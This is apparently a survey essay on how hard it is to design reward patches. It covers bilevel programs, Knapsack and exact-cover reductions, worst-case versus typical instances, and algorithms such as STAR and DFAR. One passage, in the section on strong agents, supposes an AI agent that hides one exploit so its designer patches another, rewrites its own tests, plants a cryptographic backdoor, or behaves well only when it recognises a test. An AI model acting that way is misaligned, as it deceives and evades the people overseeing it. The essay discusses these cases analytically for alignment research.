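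### Choices that don't affect each other

Banihashem and colleagues found that their problem is easy when the agent's actions have no influence on which state comes next. An example is a model that answers a stream of unrelated questions. The designer can then deal with each state separately. In each one, she picks the permitted action with the highest original reward, raises its reward, and cuts any competing reward that is above a threshold x down to x. The threshold is the solution to

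$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \big[\bar{R}(s,a) - x\big]^+ \;=\; x - \bar{R}(s,a^*) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}$$

where a* is the permitted action, μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, and the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. The left side is the total she cuts from the competing actions, and the right side is the amount she adds to a*.

Suppose that for one question the original reward is 10 for flattery, 6 for an honest answer and 4 for a refusal, and that flattery is forbidden. If ε is 0.1 and this question makes up 5 per cent of the stream, the honest answer must score at least 0.1/0.05 = 2 more than flattery. The designer cuts flattery from 10 to the threshold of 7, raises the honest answer from 6 to 9 and leaves the refusal alone. This change has size √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. A bonus alone or a penalty alone would have to be 6.

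When actions do affect later states, the designer can't set the rewards one state at a time, because a reward in one state changes the value of every action that leads there. The hardness proof, with its teams and workers, relies on this dependence.

A shared budget can link choices that are otherwise separate. This is why the Knapsack reduction of Ben-Porat and colleagues works even though the robot's actions in one room don't affect the others.

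Two other restrictions make their problem easy. One is to trees without randomness, where each state can be reached in only one way. Each policy then leads to a single end point, and there can't be more end points than states, so the designer can check which end points are within her budget and pick the one she likes best. If chance decides some of the moves, or if different paths can lead to the same state, the problem is NP-hard again.

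The other restriction is on the rewards. Suppose nothing happens by chance and all the original rewards are multiples of some fixed amount. A network with five steps and ten actions at each step has 100,000 paths. But if each reward is between 0 and 1 and is a multiple of 0.1, the agent's total can take only 51 values. For each state, the designer needs to keep only her own best result at each total, which is at most 51 combinations. Ben-Porat and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that finds the best bonuses exactly, in time that grows with the number of possible totals rather than the number of paths. The hardness for these worlds therefore depends on rewards that can take very many values. Abel and colleagues' result about rewards with few values doesn't conflict with this, because they restrict the rewards the designer may choose, not the ones she is given.

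### The size of the agent's problem

Optimisation researchers have studied two-level problems for decades without reference to AI. The simplest kind is the *bilevel linear program*, in which the designer chooses some numbers, the agent responds by choosing others, and both have linear objectives and constraints. Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that these problems are NP-hard. Buchheim proved in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) that the yes-or-no version is in NP. According to the paper, the agent's best response is easy to compute once the designer's decision is fixed, but it is hard to decide whether any of the agent's many possible responses is compatible with everything the designer requires.

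The problem is still NP-complete when the designer controls only a single number between 0 and 1, as Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) proved in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*. With enough digits, that number can encode a truth value for every variable in a long logical formula. In base 3, for example, she can write "true, false, true" as 0.202, which equals 20/27. Sugishita and Carvalho construct an agent whose best response depends on these digits in such a way that choosing the right number amounts to solving the formula.

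An efficient algorithm can find a *local* optimum for this one-number problem, meaning a setting that no small adjustment would improve. But it is hard to tell whether a very different setting would be better.

In the problem just described, the designer's number changes what the agent can do, whereas a reward patch changes what the agent gets for doing it. Sugishita and Carvalho also cover this second case, with a pricing problem in which the designer sets one price that appears only in the agent's objective and leaves its options unchanged. This is similar to choosing the weight of a single penalty term, and it too is NP-complete. But the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of problem the agent is solving. If the agent is choosing routes through a network and the designer sets the tolls, earlier work found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of tolls.

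The picture changes again when the agent's decisions come in whole units, such as how many lorries to send or whether to accept a job. Jeroslow proved that the version with yes-or-no decisions is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, extended this to whole numbers in general, which had been an open question for 40 years. They also worked out what happens if some part of the problem has a fixed size while the rest can grow:

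| Type of decision | Nothing fixed | Number of designer's variables fixed | Number of agent's variables fixed | Number of agent's constraints fixed | Total number of variables fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any real number | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| Any whole number | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Whole number, zero or more | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P |
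| Yes or no | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P |

When the variables are real numbers, the problem gets easier if the agent is small, but not if only the designer is. With whole numbers, a small agent reduces the problem from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, but the designer's own search may still be hard. The class Δ₂ᵖ, which lies between NP and Σ₂ᵖ, appears in the last row because a designer with, say, three yes-or-no decisions has only eight patches to try, and most of the remaining work is finding the agent's response to each. Fixing the number of constraints is less useful when the agent chooses whole numbers, since someone choosing what to buy on a single budget has only one constraint but still faces a Knapsack problem.

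To apply this to reward design, we can write the agent's planning problem in a Markov decision process as a linear program. It has one variable for each state-action pair, which records how often the agent takes that action in that state, and one constraint for each state. The number of variables or constraints is therefore small only when the environment is small. This is little help in designing a coding agent, because the agent's possible states include every arrangement of files on a computer.

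Problems of this kind drop to NP whenever the agent's own problem is known to be easy. As Sugishita and Carvalho explain, anyone shown a patch and the agent's response can then quickly check that the response is the best one. This applies to planning in an environment small enough to write out state by state. If the agent is instead scheduling deliveries or packing containers, its own problem may be NP-hard, and there may be no known quick way to check that its answer is the best one. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the pricing problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for such agents, even when the designer can change only the agent's payoffs.

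Hardness results for bilevel programs in general may not apply to reward design, because a hard class of problems can contain easy special cases, as the example of network tolls shows. Easiness results do carry over, since every special case of an easy class is easy. The agents in the general hardness proofs decode digits and test logical formulas because their constraints were built for that purpose, whereas a Markov decision process allows only constraints of a particular form. The four theorems about reward and penalty design are therefore better evidence about patching than the general results, even though the general results are often stronger.

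### How smoothly the agent responds

The shape of the agent's problem matters as well as its size. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) proved that when both objectives in a two-level problem are polynomials, deciding whether the designer can do better than a given threshold is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if the polynomials have degree five or less. The designer's result, as a function of the patch, can also be almost any function that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, including functions that jump.

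The favourable case is an agent whose objective is *strongly convex*, meaning roughly that its costs form a bowl with a single lowest point. Suppose the agent chooses a number y between −1 and 1, and the designer chooses x. If the agent's cost is (y − x)², its best response is y = x, which moves smoothly as x changes within that range. If its cost is −xy, it chooses −1 whenever x is negative and 1 whenever x is positive, so a tiny change in x can reverse its behaviour. The second cost is still convex in the ordinary sense, because a straight line counts as convex. Bolte and colleagues show that ordinary convexity doesn't help much, since it still allows the designer's result to jump any number of times.

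An agent that plans perfectly in a Markov decision process behaves like the second example. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that two bonus schemes can be arbitrarily close and still give the designer completely different results, as in the earlier example with three routes. They also mention work by Yu and Ho, who avoid such jumps by assuming an agent with bounded rationality. That assumption may be closer to how trained systems behave, and it lets the designer improve a patch in small steps. But a smooth problem can still have many local optima, so small steps won't necessarily find the best patch.

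## Worst-case instances and the instances designers meet

The easy cases so far all have some special feature, such as a fixed target policy or actions that don't affect later states. A problem without one may still be easy on most of the instances a designer meets, because the hardness theorems concern only the worst case.

### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

For any single instance, some very short program prints the best patch, because the program only has to contain the answer. Finding that program may take a lot of work, but we can't infer how much from NP-hardness. The same is true for all instances up to any fixed size, because there are finitely many of them and a big enough table could hold every answer.

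Sometimes a problem's hardness matters only at unrealistically large sizes. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2012) discusses finding a "cult" in a social network, a small group whose members have nearly all their links with one another. For one version of the problem, an algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/10) steps on a network of n people. On a network of 2⁶⁰ people, which is more than a billion billion, it takes 2⁶⁴ steps, or only 16 per person. With 2⁸⁰ people it would take 2²⁵⁶ steps, which no computer could ever carry out.

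A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how common hard instances are. Suppose we double the length of each instance of an NP-complete problem by adding extra bits at the front, and make the answer "no" unless all the extra bits are zero. The new problem is still NP-complete, because it includes the original problem as the case where the extra bits are all zero. But with 100 extra bits, a random instance has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being nontrivial.

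The number of hard instances can't be too small, though. If a fast algorithm failed on only a million instances of each size, a programmer could add a table with those million answers. Complexity theorists therefore expect every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem to fail on a number of instances that grows faster than any polynomial. These failures can still be a tiny share of all instances. Among instances 1,000 bits long, 10³⁰ failures would be about one in 10²⁷¹.

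### Average-case and smoothed analysis

To say anything about typical instances, we need a different measure of running time. Let T(x) be the number of steps an algorithm takes on instance x. For instances of size n, the three usual measures are

$$\text{worst case: } \max_{x} T(x) \qquad \text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\,[T(x)] \qquad \text{smoothed: } \max_{x} \, \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[T(x + \sigma g)]$$

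*Average-case* analysis measures the expected running time on an instance drawn at random from a distribution Dₙ. Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, is a standard example. It picks one item, splits the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, every split leaves one part empty, and sorting a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons. If the million items are in random order, it takes about 25 million on average. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Quicksort is usually faster than methods with better worst-case guarantees, but that an attacker who chooses the input can force the slow case.

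An average running time depends on the distribution of instances, and nobody knows the distribution of real problems. *Smoothed analysis* needs a weaker assumption. An adversary picks the worst instance, and then small random noise changes the numbers in it. If the expected time is still low, the slow instances must depend on very precise numbers, which real data rarely have. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method, a technique for linear programming, had worked well for decades even though some contrived inputs make standard versions take exponential time. They proved that a version of the method takes polynomial time on average once the input contains a little noise.

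A similar result for Knapsack bears directly on reward design. In the earlier robot vacuum example, the designer had three rooms and eight possible sets of rooms to fix. She can discard any set if another costs no more and is worth at least as much. Fixing the hall has the same cost and value as fixing the bedroom, for example, so she needs to keep only one of the two. Six sets remain, including the best one within her budget. With sixty rooms, the remaining list could be enormous. But René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2003 that if the items' values contain random variation, the expected length of the list grows only polynomially with the number of items. A standard algorithm builds the list one item at a time, so a designer whose valuations are somewhat noisy can expect to find the best bonuses quickly.

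This covers only worlds that amount to a Knapsack problem, like the one with separate rooms. We have less reason to expect noise to help with the problem Banihashem and colleagues studied, because much of its hardness comes from which teams include which workers, and small changes to the rewards don't change that. The four theorems about reward and penalty design are worst-case results, so we can't infer from them how often a designer would meet a hard instance.

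### The dispute over the Unique Games Conjecture

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed the same question for AI alignment as a whole in early 2015 or before. In the opening post, *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, 27chaos worried that a conjecture in complexity theory was bad news for "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests.

Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002. Imagine a network in which every point needs one of k colours. Each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it's easy to find: choose a colour for one point, follow the links to work out the rest, and start again with another colour if there is a clash. If the best colouring breaks even 1 per cent of the rules, this method can fail, because one bad link spoils everything that follows from it.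 Khot conjectured that with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where at least 99 per cent of the rules can hold from networks where at most 1 per cent can. (The full conjecture makes the same claim for any pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.)

27chaos argued that human values also make many conflicting demands that limited resources can never fully meet, so maximising those values is essentially the same problem. The post conceded that not every instance of such a problem is hard.

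One commenter objected that the conjecture had no compelling support. That objection no longer holds. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Aaronson's account of OpenAI's mathematical results of 6 October 2026, which included a proof of the conjecture.

The commenter's other objections don't depend on whether the conjecture is true. Nobody had shown that satisfying human values belongs to the hard class. To show this, 27chaos would have needed to reduce the colouring problem to the problem of human values, and pointing out a resemblance between them wasn't enough. Even if the general problem were hard, the instance designers face might not be, because nobody chose human values to make it difficult. Another participant added that real problems have structure that abstract networks lack, because physical things mostly interact with their neighbours.

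Another reply compared the argument to a common mistake about computer programs. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, but it's easy to write one that will. This matters especially for patching, because the designer creates much of her own instance. If she can't find a good patch for one training environment, she may be able to simplify the environment. Gwern gives the physical example of a warehouse robot that navigates badly, whose owners can paint lines on the floor.

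A commenter called JoshuaZ argued instead that hard instances do come up in practice. The courier's round-trip problem also involves distances between places, but difficult instances of one version occur in circuit-board design. JoshuaZ also thought that average instances of most natural NP-complete problems look about as hard as the worst ones, but said that the evidence was mainly empirical and that nobody had made the claim mathematically precise. One suggested approach was to use variants of the exponential time hypothesis.

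The research Barak describes doesn't support either side in general. For unique games, a standard algorithm succeeds on random networks, and researchers found hard instances so difficult to construct that Barak guessed the conjecture was false. The 2026 proof shows he was wrong, so a problem can be NP-hard even when experts struggle for years to find instances that defeat their algorithms. But for the related problem of finding an unusually dense group in a network, random instances seem to be the hardest.

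With 3-SAT, the answer depends on how many clauses the random formulas have per variable. Each clause can be satisfied in any of three ways, so a random assignment of true and false fails it one time in eight. Random formulas with fewer than about 4.26 clauses per variable usually have a solution, and a method called survey propagation is very good at finding one. With ten clauses per variable, hardly any formula has a solution. For 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the chance that any of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments works is less than one in 10²⁷.

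But it is much harder to *prove* that a particular formula of this second kind has no solution. Uriel Feige hypothesised in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so for even half of such formulas without sometimes rejecting one that is almost satisfiable. Barak thought a proof of this was far beyond existing techniques, even assuming P ≠ NP. So average-case hardness doesn't follow automatically from NP-hardness. For designers whose agents face problems too large to solve exactly, finding a patch that works may be much easier than proving that no bad response remains.

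### Where hardness predicted practice and where it didn't

Satisfiability is the best-known case in which worst-case hardness was a poor guide to difficulty in practice. It is NP-complete, yet the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, describes it as "solved all the time in practice". Engineers use satisfiability solvers to check hardware and software designs. Gwern mentions that solvers can handle planning problems with millions of variables and clauses.

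Typical solvers guess a value for one variable and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they record the combination of values that caused it so that they never try it again. On formulas from real designs, a few such records can eliminate a huge number of possibilities, because the designs consist of parts that interact in limited ways. Random formulas lack this structure, so a formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is. Barak notes that the random 3-SAT formulas in solver competitions had only a few hundred variables.

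Training neural networks is another case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with three units can fit a given set of examples exactly. Engineers now train networks with many billions of parameters by solving an easier problem that serves their purpose. They accept a good fit instead of the best possible one, and they use networks far larger than the smallest that could do the job, which makes a good fit easier to find.

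Cryptography is the great success for hardness on typical instances. Computers choose secret keys at random, so a code is useless unless nearly every key is hard to break. *Respect the P v NP Problem* observes that by June 2026, AI and other advances in computing had delivered most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP, while codes remained unbroken. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that no break of widely used encryption was publicly known in late November, but that Aaronson was "virtually certain" AI labs were holding back major cryptographic results.

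These codes don't get their security from NP-hardness, however. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cryptosystem based on Knapsack, and Adi Shamir broke the basic version within a few years. Knapsack is still NP-hard, but Merkle and Hellman had to give their instances a hidden structure so that the intended recipient could decode the message, and Shamir found a way to exploit that structure. The RSA system, which lasted much longer, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem that most experts don't believe is NP-hard. Cryptographers look for ways to generate instances that are nearly always hard, then spend decades trying to break them.

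Worst-case hardness does carry over to random instances in one area, problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that an algorithm able to solve random instances of certain lattice problems could also solve the worst instances of a related problem. The papers on reward design don't contain a reduction of this kind.

Reward functions come from engineering tasks, as the formulas for checking hardware do, so satisfiability is probably a better guide to them than cryptography, where problems are chosen to be hard. The analogy could fail because solver developers have had large public collections of real formulas to practise on, while the published evidence on choosing optimal patches comes mostly from small test environments.

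### Whether a strong agent makes every case the worst case

A capable agent may seem to undermine this comparison, because it looks for weaknesses. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) responds to the objection that worst-case results have little bearing on practice by arguing that powerful optimisers with misaligned objectives seek out edge cases, and so turn every deployment into a worst-case scenario.

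An agent that looks for loopholes picks the *response* to a particular patch that is worst for the designer, whereas the hardness theorems concern the worst *instance*, which includes the environment, the original objective and the patches available to the designer. The bilevel formula already assumes that the agent finds its best response every time, so making the agent more intelligent doesn't strengthen that assumption.

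In the three-room example, the designer has the same eight combinations to check however clever the robot becomes. If the robot breaks ties against her, she needs to offer slightly more reward than each threshold, but this doesn't make her search any harder.

Greater capability can still make the instance worse without anyone intending it. In the heroin story, for example, the programmers faced a larger problem after each patch. A larger problem may take more computing power, and the designer is less likely to know everything in it, though it isn't necessarily hard in the technical sense.

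An agent may also be able to influence its instance deliberately. A coding agent that can install software or rewrite its own tests can change which actions are available later. An agent that expects to be retrained could hide one exploit and let the designer find another, so that she patches that one instead. In these cases the agent partly chooses the designer's next instance, so the assumption that nobody picks instances adversarially no longer holds.

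To exploit computational hardness, though, the agent would have to create an instance that is actually hard. Yao describes one way to do this with cryptography. A system behaves safely unless its input contains a secret code, and it checks for the code in a way that keeps anyone without the key from working out which inputs will trigger the bad behaviour. Finding those inputs is hard for typical keys as well as in the worst case. But an agent could set this up only if it had considerable control over its own code or training and a reason to care about what happens after the current task. Such an agent would have simpler options, such as behaving well whenever it recognises a test. That would defeat the designer however much computing power she had, because she would lack the information she needed.

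Yao also argues that average-case analysis is dangerous when a single failure could be catastrophic, or when a system might behave well in testing and badly afterwards. These are good reasons to want a guarantee that covers every input, but they don't show that such a guarantee is hard to obtain for a particular system. A calculator program with no code for deleting files will not delete files on any input, and a programmer can quickly confirm this. We can require safety on every input while caring only about how long it takes to check the systems we actually build.

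### From worst-case theorems to claims about alignment

Yao's main computational theorem is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a single input that leads to harm. The proof turns any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Like the reductions for reward design, it shows that some systems are hard to check, but not that a trained model is likely to be one of them.

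Nobody needs literally perfect safety, so it matters a great deal whether the result extends to small error rates. Yao proves that it does when the tolerance is below the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have. Suppose a system's input is 30 bits long and every input is equally likely. One bad input gives an error rate of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A tolerance lower than that allows no bad inputs, so the designer is still demanding perfection.

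Yao then argues that high-stakes uses need an error rate of about one in a billion, and that checking for this rate is intractable in any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem covers only error rates below a threshold, which by Yao's own estimate shrinks exponentially as systems become more complex. With 100-bit inputs, the threshold is about one in 10³⁰, far below one in a billion. The theorem therefore stops applying to any fixed error rate once the system is complex enough, although Yao's argument depends on it applying to such systems.

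Above the threshold, a designer can estimate the error rate by testing. About three billion random tests without a failure would give her 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. She might not be able to run that many, the tests might not resemble real use, and the system might behave differently when it detects a test. These are serious obstacles, but none follows from coNP-completeness.

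Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method for certifying that a system is aligned can be *sound*, *complete* and *tractable* at once, although any two are possible. A sound method never approves a misaligned system, a complete method never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable method runs in polynomial time.

Part of the argument relies on an earlier proof that checking properties of neural networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete method is fast on every network. Agarwal accepts that exact solvers, despite taking exponential time in the worst case, work in practice on components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers and small safety-critical classifiers. Today's large language models are far bigger, and it is unclear how anyone would write down "aligned" as a property for a solver to check.

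The other part is about limited evidence. Agarwal's running example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except when x is between those values, so a tester who never tries such an input can't tell them apart. This limits testing from the outside, but a developer can also look inside the system and check θ directly. The proof assumes that the method learns only from the system's outputs on a finite set of inputs, so it doesn't cover methods that analyse the network itself.

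Agarwal's experiment shows why the difference matters. A small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was supposed to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that calculates limits on the output for a whole area at once, certified areas of up to 49 per cent of the square but was inconclusive at 64 per cent and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the three-way conflict.

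However, this network would be easy to check exactly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines can divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and a computer could check every corner almost instantly. The fast method failed on this easy instance because its estimates were too crude.

Both papers are about certifying a finished system, but a designer patching an objective can still choose between patches. She doesn't need a complete method, one that recognises every acceptable patch. If a sound and fast method rejects an acceptable patch, she can try another, and she needs only one that passes. However, the patches she can certify may perform worse than those she can't.

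## Approximate and heuristic solvers

A designer who will accept a patch somewhat larger than necessary can choose from several algorithms. Some come with a proof of how close the result is to the best possible patch. Others search without such a proof, so she has to judge the result herself.

### Nearly optimal bonuses for a slightly larger budget

Ben-Porat and colleagues give two fast algorithms for placing bonuses under a budget. The first, STAR, is for trees in which some moves are random. The robot vacuum cleaner's world of three separate rooms is an example.

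STAR works in four steps:

1. For each action in each state, calculate the agent's *shortfall*. This is how much less the agent would score by taking that action instead of its favourite, if it followed its own preferences afterwards. A bonus of exactly this size makes the agent indifferent.
2. Divide the budget into small equal units, and round each shortfall up to a whole number of units.
3. Start from the end states. For each state and each number of units, find the highest value the designer can get from there on. Where chance picks the next state, she has to split the units among all the possibilities in advance, so STAR looks for the best split.
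4. Work back to the starting state, reusing the results already computed, and read off the best way to spend the whole budget.

In the first step, the designer can calculate the bonus for each change of behaviour separately. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a bonus lower in the tree doesn't make an action higher up more attractive if she never offers more than she needs to. A bonus of the minimum size only makes the new behaviour as good for the agent as the old one, so the agent's expected total reward from every state stays the same as it was without the patch.

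With units of 1, STAR finds that the robot's designer gets nothing with a budget below 5, a value of 5 with a budget of 5, a value of 7 with budgets from 6 to 9, and a value of 10 with a budget of 10. Suppose the shortfalls in the hall and the bedroom were 5.3 and 4.7 instead of 5 each. Their total would still fit the budget of 10, but STAR would round them up to 6 and 5 and miss the combination. A slightly larger budget avoids this, because rounding adds less than one unit per state.

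The guarantee follows from choosing small enough units. If V is the highest value the designer could get with a budget of B, STAR gets her at least V with a budget of B(1+α), for any α she chooses above zero. The running time is at most proportional to

$$|A| \cdot |S| \cdot k \cdot \left(\frac{|S|}{\alpha}\right)^3$$

where k is the largest number of states that can come directly after any one state. For a tree with 100 states, 4 actions, k = 3 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 1.2 trillion. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 20 minutes for that many, whereas there could be as many as 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Halving α makes the calculation eight times longer.

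The second algorithm, DFAR, is for worlds without randomness, where different paths can lead to the same state. STAR doesn't work there, because each path would bring its own share of the budget to the shared state, and one action could get several conflicting bonuses. DFAR instead keeps only the designer's best result at each total, as described earlier. This is exact when all rewards are multiples of some amount ε, and DFAR rounds other rewards to such multiples. Over H steps the rounding errors add up to at most Hε, so the designer needs a budget of B + Hε and may fall short of the best value by up to Hε. With five steps and ε = 0.01, the extra budget and the largest shortfall are each 0.05.

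Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random worlds with five steps and ten actions per step, small enough for a second program to check all 100,000 paths in each. DFAR's average result always lay between the guaranteed value and the true optimum, and it came closer to the optimum as ε got smaller. All the runs together took about 15 hours on an ordinary PC. The agent's and designer's rewards were random and unrelated to each other, so results on real tasks might differ.

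### Why rounding doesn't help with forbidden actions

Banihashem and colleagues proved that, assuming P ≠ NP, no guarantee of this kind is possible in general for finding the smallest patch that rules out forbidden actions. Both problems are NP-hard, but for different reasons.

Knapsack is hard only when the weights and values have many digits. Rounding removes most of those digits, and a small change to a weight has only a small effect on what fits in the bag. Rounding doesn't make exact cover easier, because the problem has no such numbers and its difficulty comes from which teams overlap.

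STAR and DFAR also depend on restrictions on the structure of the world. In the proof, three workers' states lead to each team's state, and chance decides which worker comes up, so the designer has to satisfy all three at once. STAR requires a tree, where two states can't lead to the same place. DFAR requires a world without randomness, where the designer only has to make one path the best. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave more general worlds to future work.

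A designer could turn any world into a tree by treating each possible history as a separate state. But four actions and 20 steps would produce more than a trillion histories, even in a deterministic world. STAR's running time would be polynomial in that number, which would make it too slow to use.

### A local search for cheaper patches

Banihashem and colleagues also propose a heuristic solver called Constrain-and-Optimize. It combines two easier tasks: finding the best policy that obeys a set of restrictions, and estimating how large a patch is needed to make one particular policy optimal.

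The search starts with the best permitted policy. It goes through the states this policy visits, beginning with those where the agent loses most by not taking its preferred action. In each state it bans the policy's current action, finds the best remaining policy, and estimates how large a patch it would need. If the new policy is better overall, the search adopts it, keeps the ban and begins another round. Otherwise it lifts the ban and tries the next state. It stops when no single ban improves the policy.

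The search always ends, because each new ban leaves fewer policies to consider. The result is never worse than the patch for the best permitted policy. But the search can miss a better patch if reaching it takes two bans and neither helps on its own.

Banihashem and colleagues tried it in three small grid worlds, including the two mentioned earlier:

- **Cliff:** The agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 1 for every other move. It must not step onto the edge of the cliff.
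- **Action hacking:** This is the world with goals worth 50, 10 and 5. The designer forbids the action leading to the first goal because an attacker might take it over.
- **Grass and mud:** Either of two goals is worth 50. The agent also earns 10 for each action it takes on grass, which the designer wants to protect.

The table compares the search with two simpler rules. One always uses the best permitted policy. The other, QGreedy, chooses the permitted policy whose largest sacrifice in any single state is smallest. The measure is again patch size minus the agent's score under the original rewards, so lower is better. The last column shows the agent's original favourite policy, which takes forbidden actions and is included only for comparison.

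| Test | Best permitted policy | QGreedy | Constrain-and-Optimize | Original favourite (not permitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 | −2.04 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 | −9.54 |

Each simple rule does badly in at least one test. In the cliff world, QGreedy's patch makes the agent move back and forth between its starting square and the one below, so it never reaches the goal. In the grass world, the best permitted policy goes around the grass to the original goal. The search instead sends the agent to the other goal, which gives a lower score but needs a smaller patch.

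The results are encouraging, but Banihashem and colleagues compared the search only with these rules, not with the true optimum, so a much better patch might exist. The method also needs a complete table of states and actions, which for the grass world covers 24 states.

### Exact solvers and their limits

Savas and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know which type of agent she faces. They find the cheapest fixed incentives using *mixed-integer linear programming*, which is linear programming where some variables must be 0 or 1. They use one such variable for each combination of type, state and action, and set it to 1 if that type takes that action in that state.

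A typical solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the minimum value. It then picks a variable, tries both 0 and 1, and repeats the process in each branch. It discards a branch whenever the branch's lower bound exceeds the value of the best solution found so far. When no branches remain, that solution is optimal. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but discarding branches can make the search much faster.

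Savas and colleagues first tried this on an online shop with four products and three types of customer. The problem had 112 yes-or-no variables, and the solver found the best discounts in 0.4 seconds. The shop first discounts only the product that no type of customer cares much about, then discounts the other three so that each type can choose a different one.

In the second example, a ride-sharing company wants a driver to go to a particular part of Austin, Texas, before rush hour. The map had 54 regions, and the driver might care about distance, congestion or both. This problem had 937 yes-or-no variables, about eight times as many as the first, and the solver ran out of memory after six hours on a desktop computer.

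They then switched to a local method, the *convex-concave procedure*. It replaces the yes-or-no variables with fractions, which leaves constraints that contain products of two unknowns. Such a product can be written as a difference between two bowl-shaped functions:

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

The minus sign turns the second bowl upside down, which makes the problem difficult. The procedure replaces that bowl with a flat approximation that touches it at the current guess, solves the resulting easy problem, and uses the answer as the next guess. In the Austin example, the procedure settled on a solution after 193 rounds and about 26 minutes.

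Savas and colleagues also bounded how far this solution was from the best one, without knowing the best one. If the company knew the driver's type, the problem would be easy and the cost would be no higher. They solved this version for each of the three types and took the highest cost. The cheapest incentives for a driver of unknown type must cost at least that much, and from this they calculated that their solution cost at most 1.52 times the minimum. No theorem guarantees such a good ratio on another map, but the company could repeat the calculation there to check.

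Problem size only roughly predicts whether an exact solver will be fast enough. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, used mixed-integer programming to place rewards in two grid worlds. Each step of their calculation took between 0.2 and 354 seconds in a grid of 36 squares, but between 1.9 and 85 seconds in a grid of 100. They suspect that the smaller grid happened to be a harder instance.

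### Gradient methods

None of these methods can handle an agent that works from screen images or text, because there are far too many possible states to list. Engineers train such agents with gradient methods, which repeatedly make small adjustments in whichever direction improves the result. A designer could try to adjust her patch the same way.

The obstacle is that small adjustments to a patch usually have no effect on a perfect planner. In the earlier example with three routes, the agent stays on the first route whether the bonus on the second is 0.3 or 0.6, so the designer can't tell which way to go. Researchers get round this by assuming that the agent also gets some reward for keeping its choices random. If b is the bonus and τ is the strength of the preference for randomness, and we ignore the third route, the agent takes the second route with probability

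$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-b)/\tau}}$$

With τ = 0.1 and a bonus of 0.5, this is about 0.7 per cent. It rises as the bonus grows, so the designer can see that she should offer more. With τ = 0.01, it is about 2 in 10²², which is too small to observe in practice, so she again cannot tell that she should offer more.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, use this kind of agent in a method that adjusts the designer's choice x and the agent's policy y together. The "penalty" in the title is part of the solver and not a patch. It penalises any y that falls short of the agent's best response:

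$$\min_{x,\,y} \; f(x,y) + \lambda \Big[ \max_{y'} V_x(y') - V_x(y) \Big]$$

Here f is the designer's loss, V_x(y) is the agent's score for policy y when the designer has chosen x, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In each round, the method trains an agent until it is close to its best response to the current x, uses that agent to estimate which small changes to x and y would reduce the loss plus the penalty, and then makes those changes.

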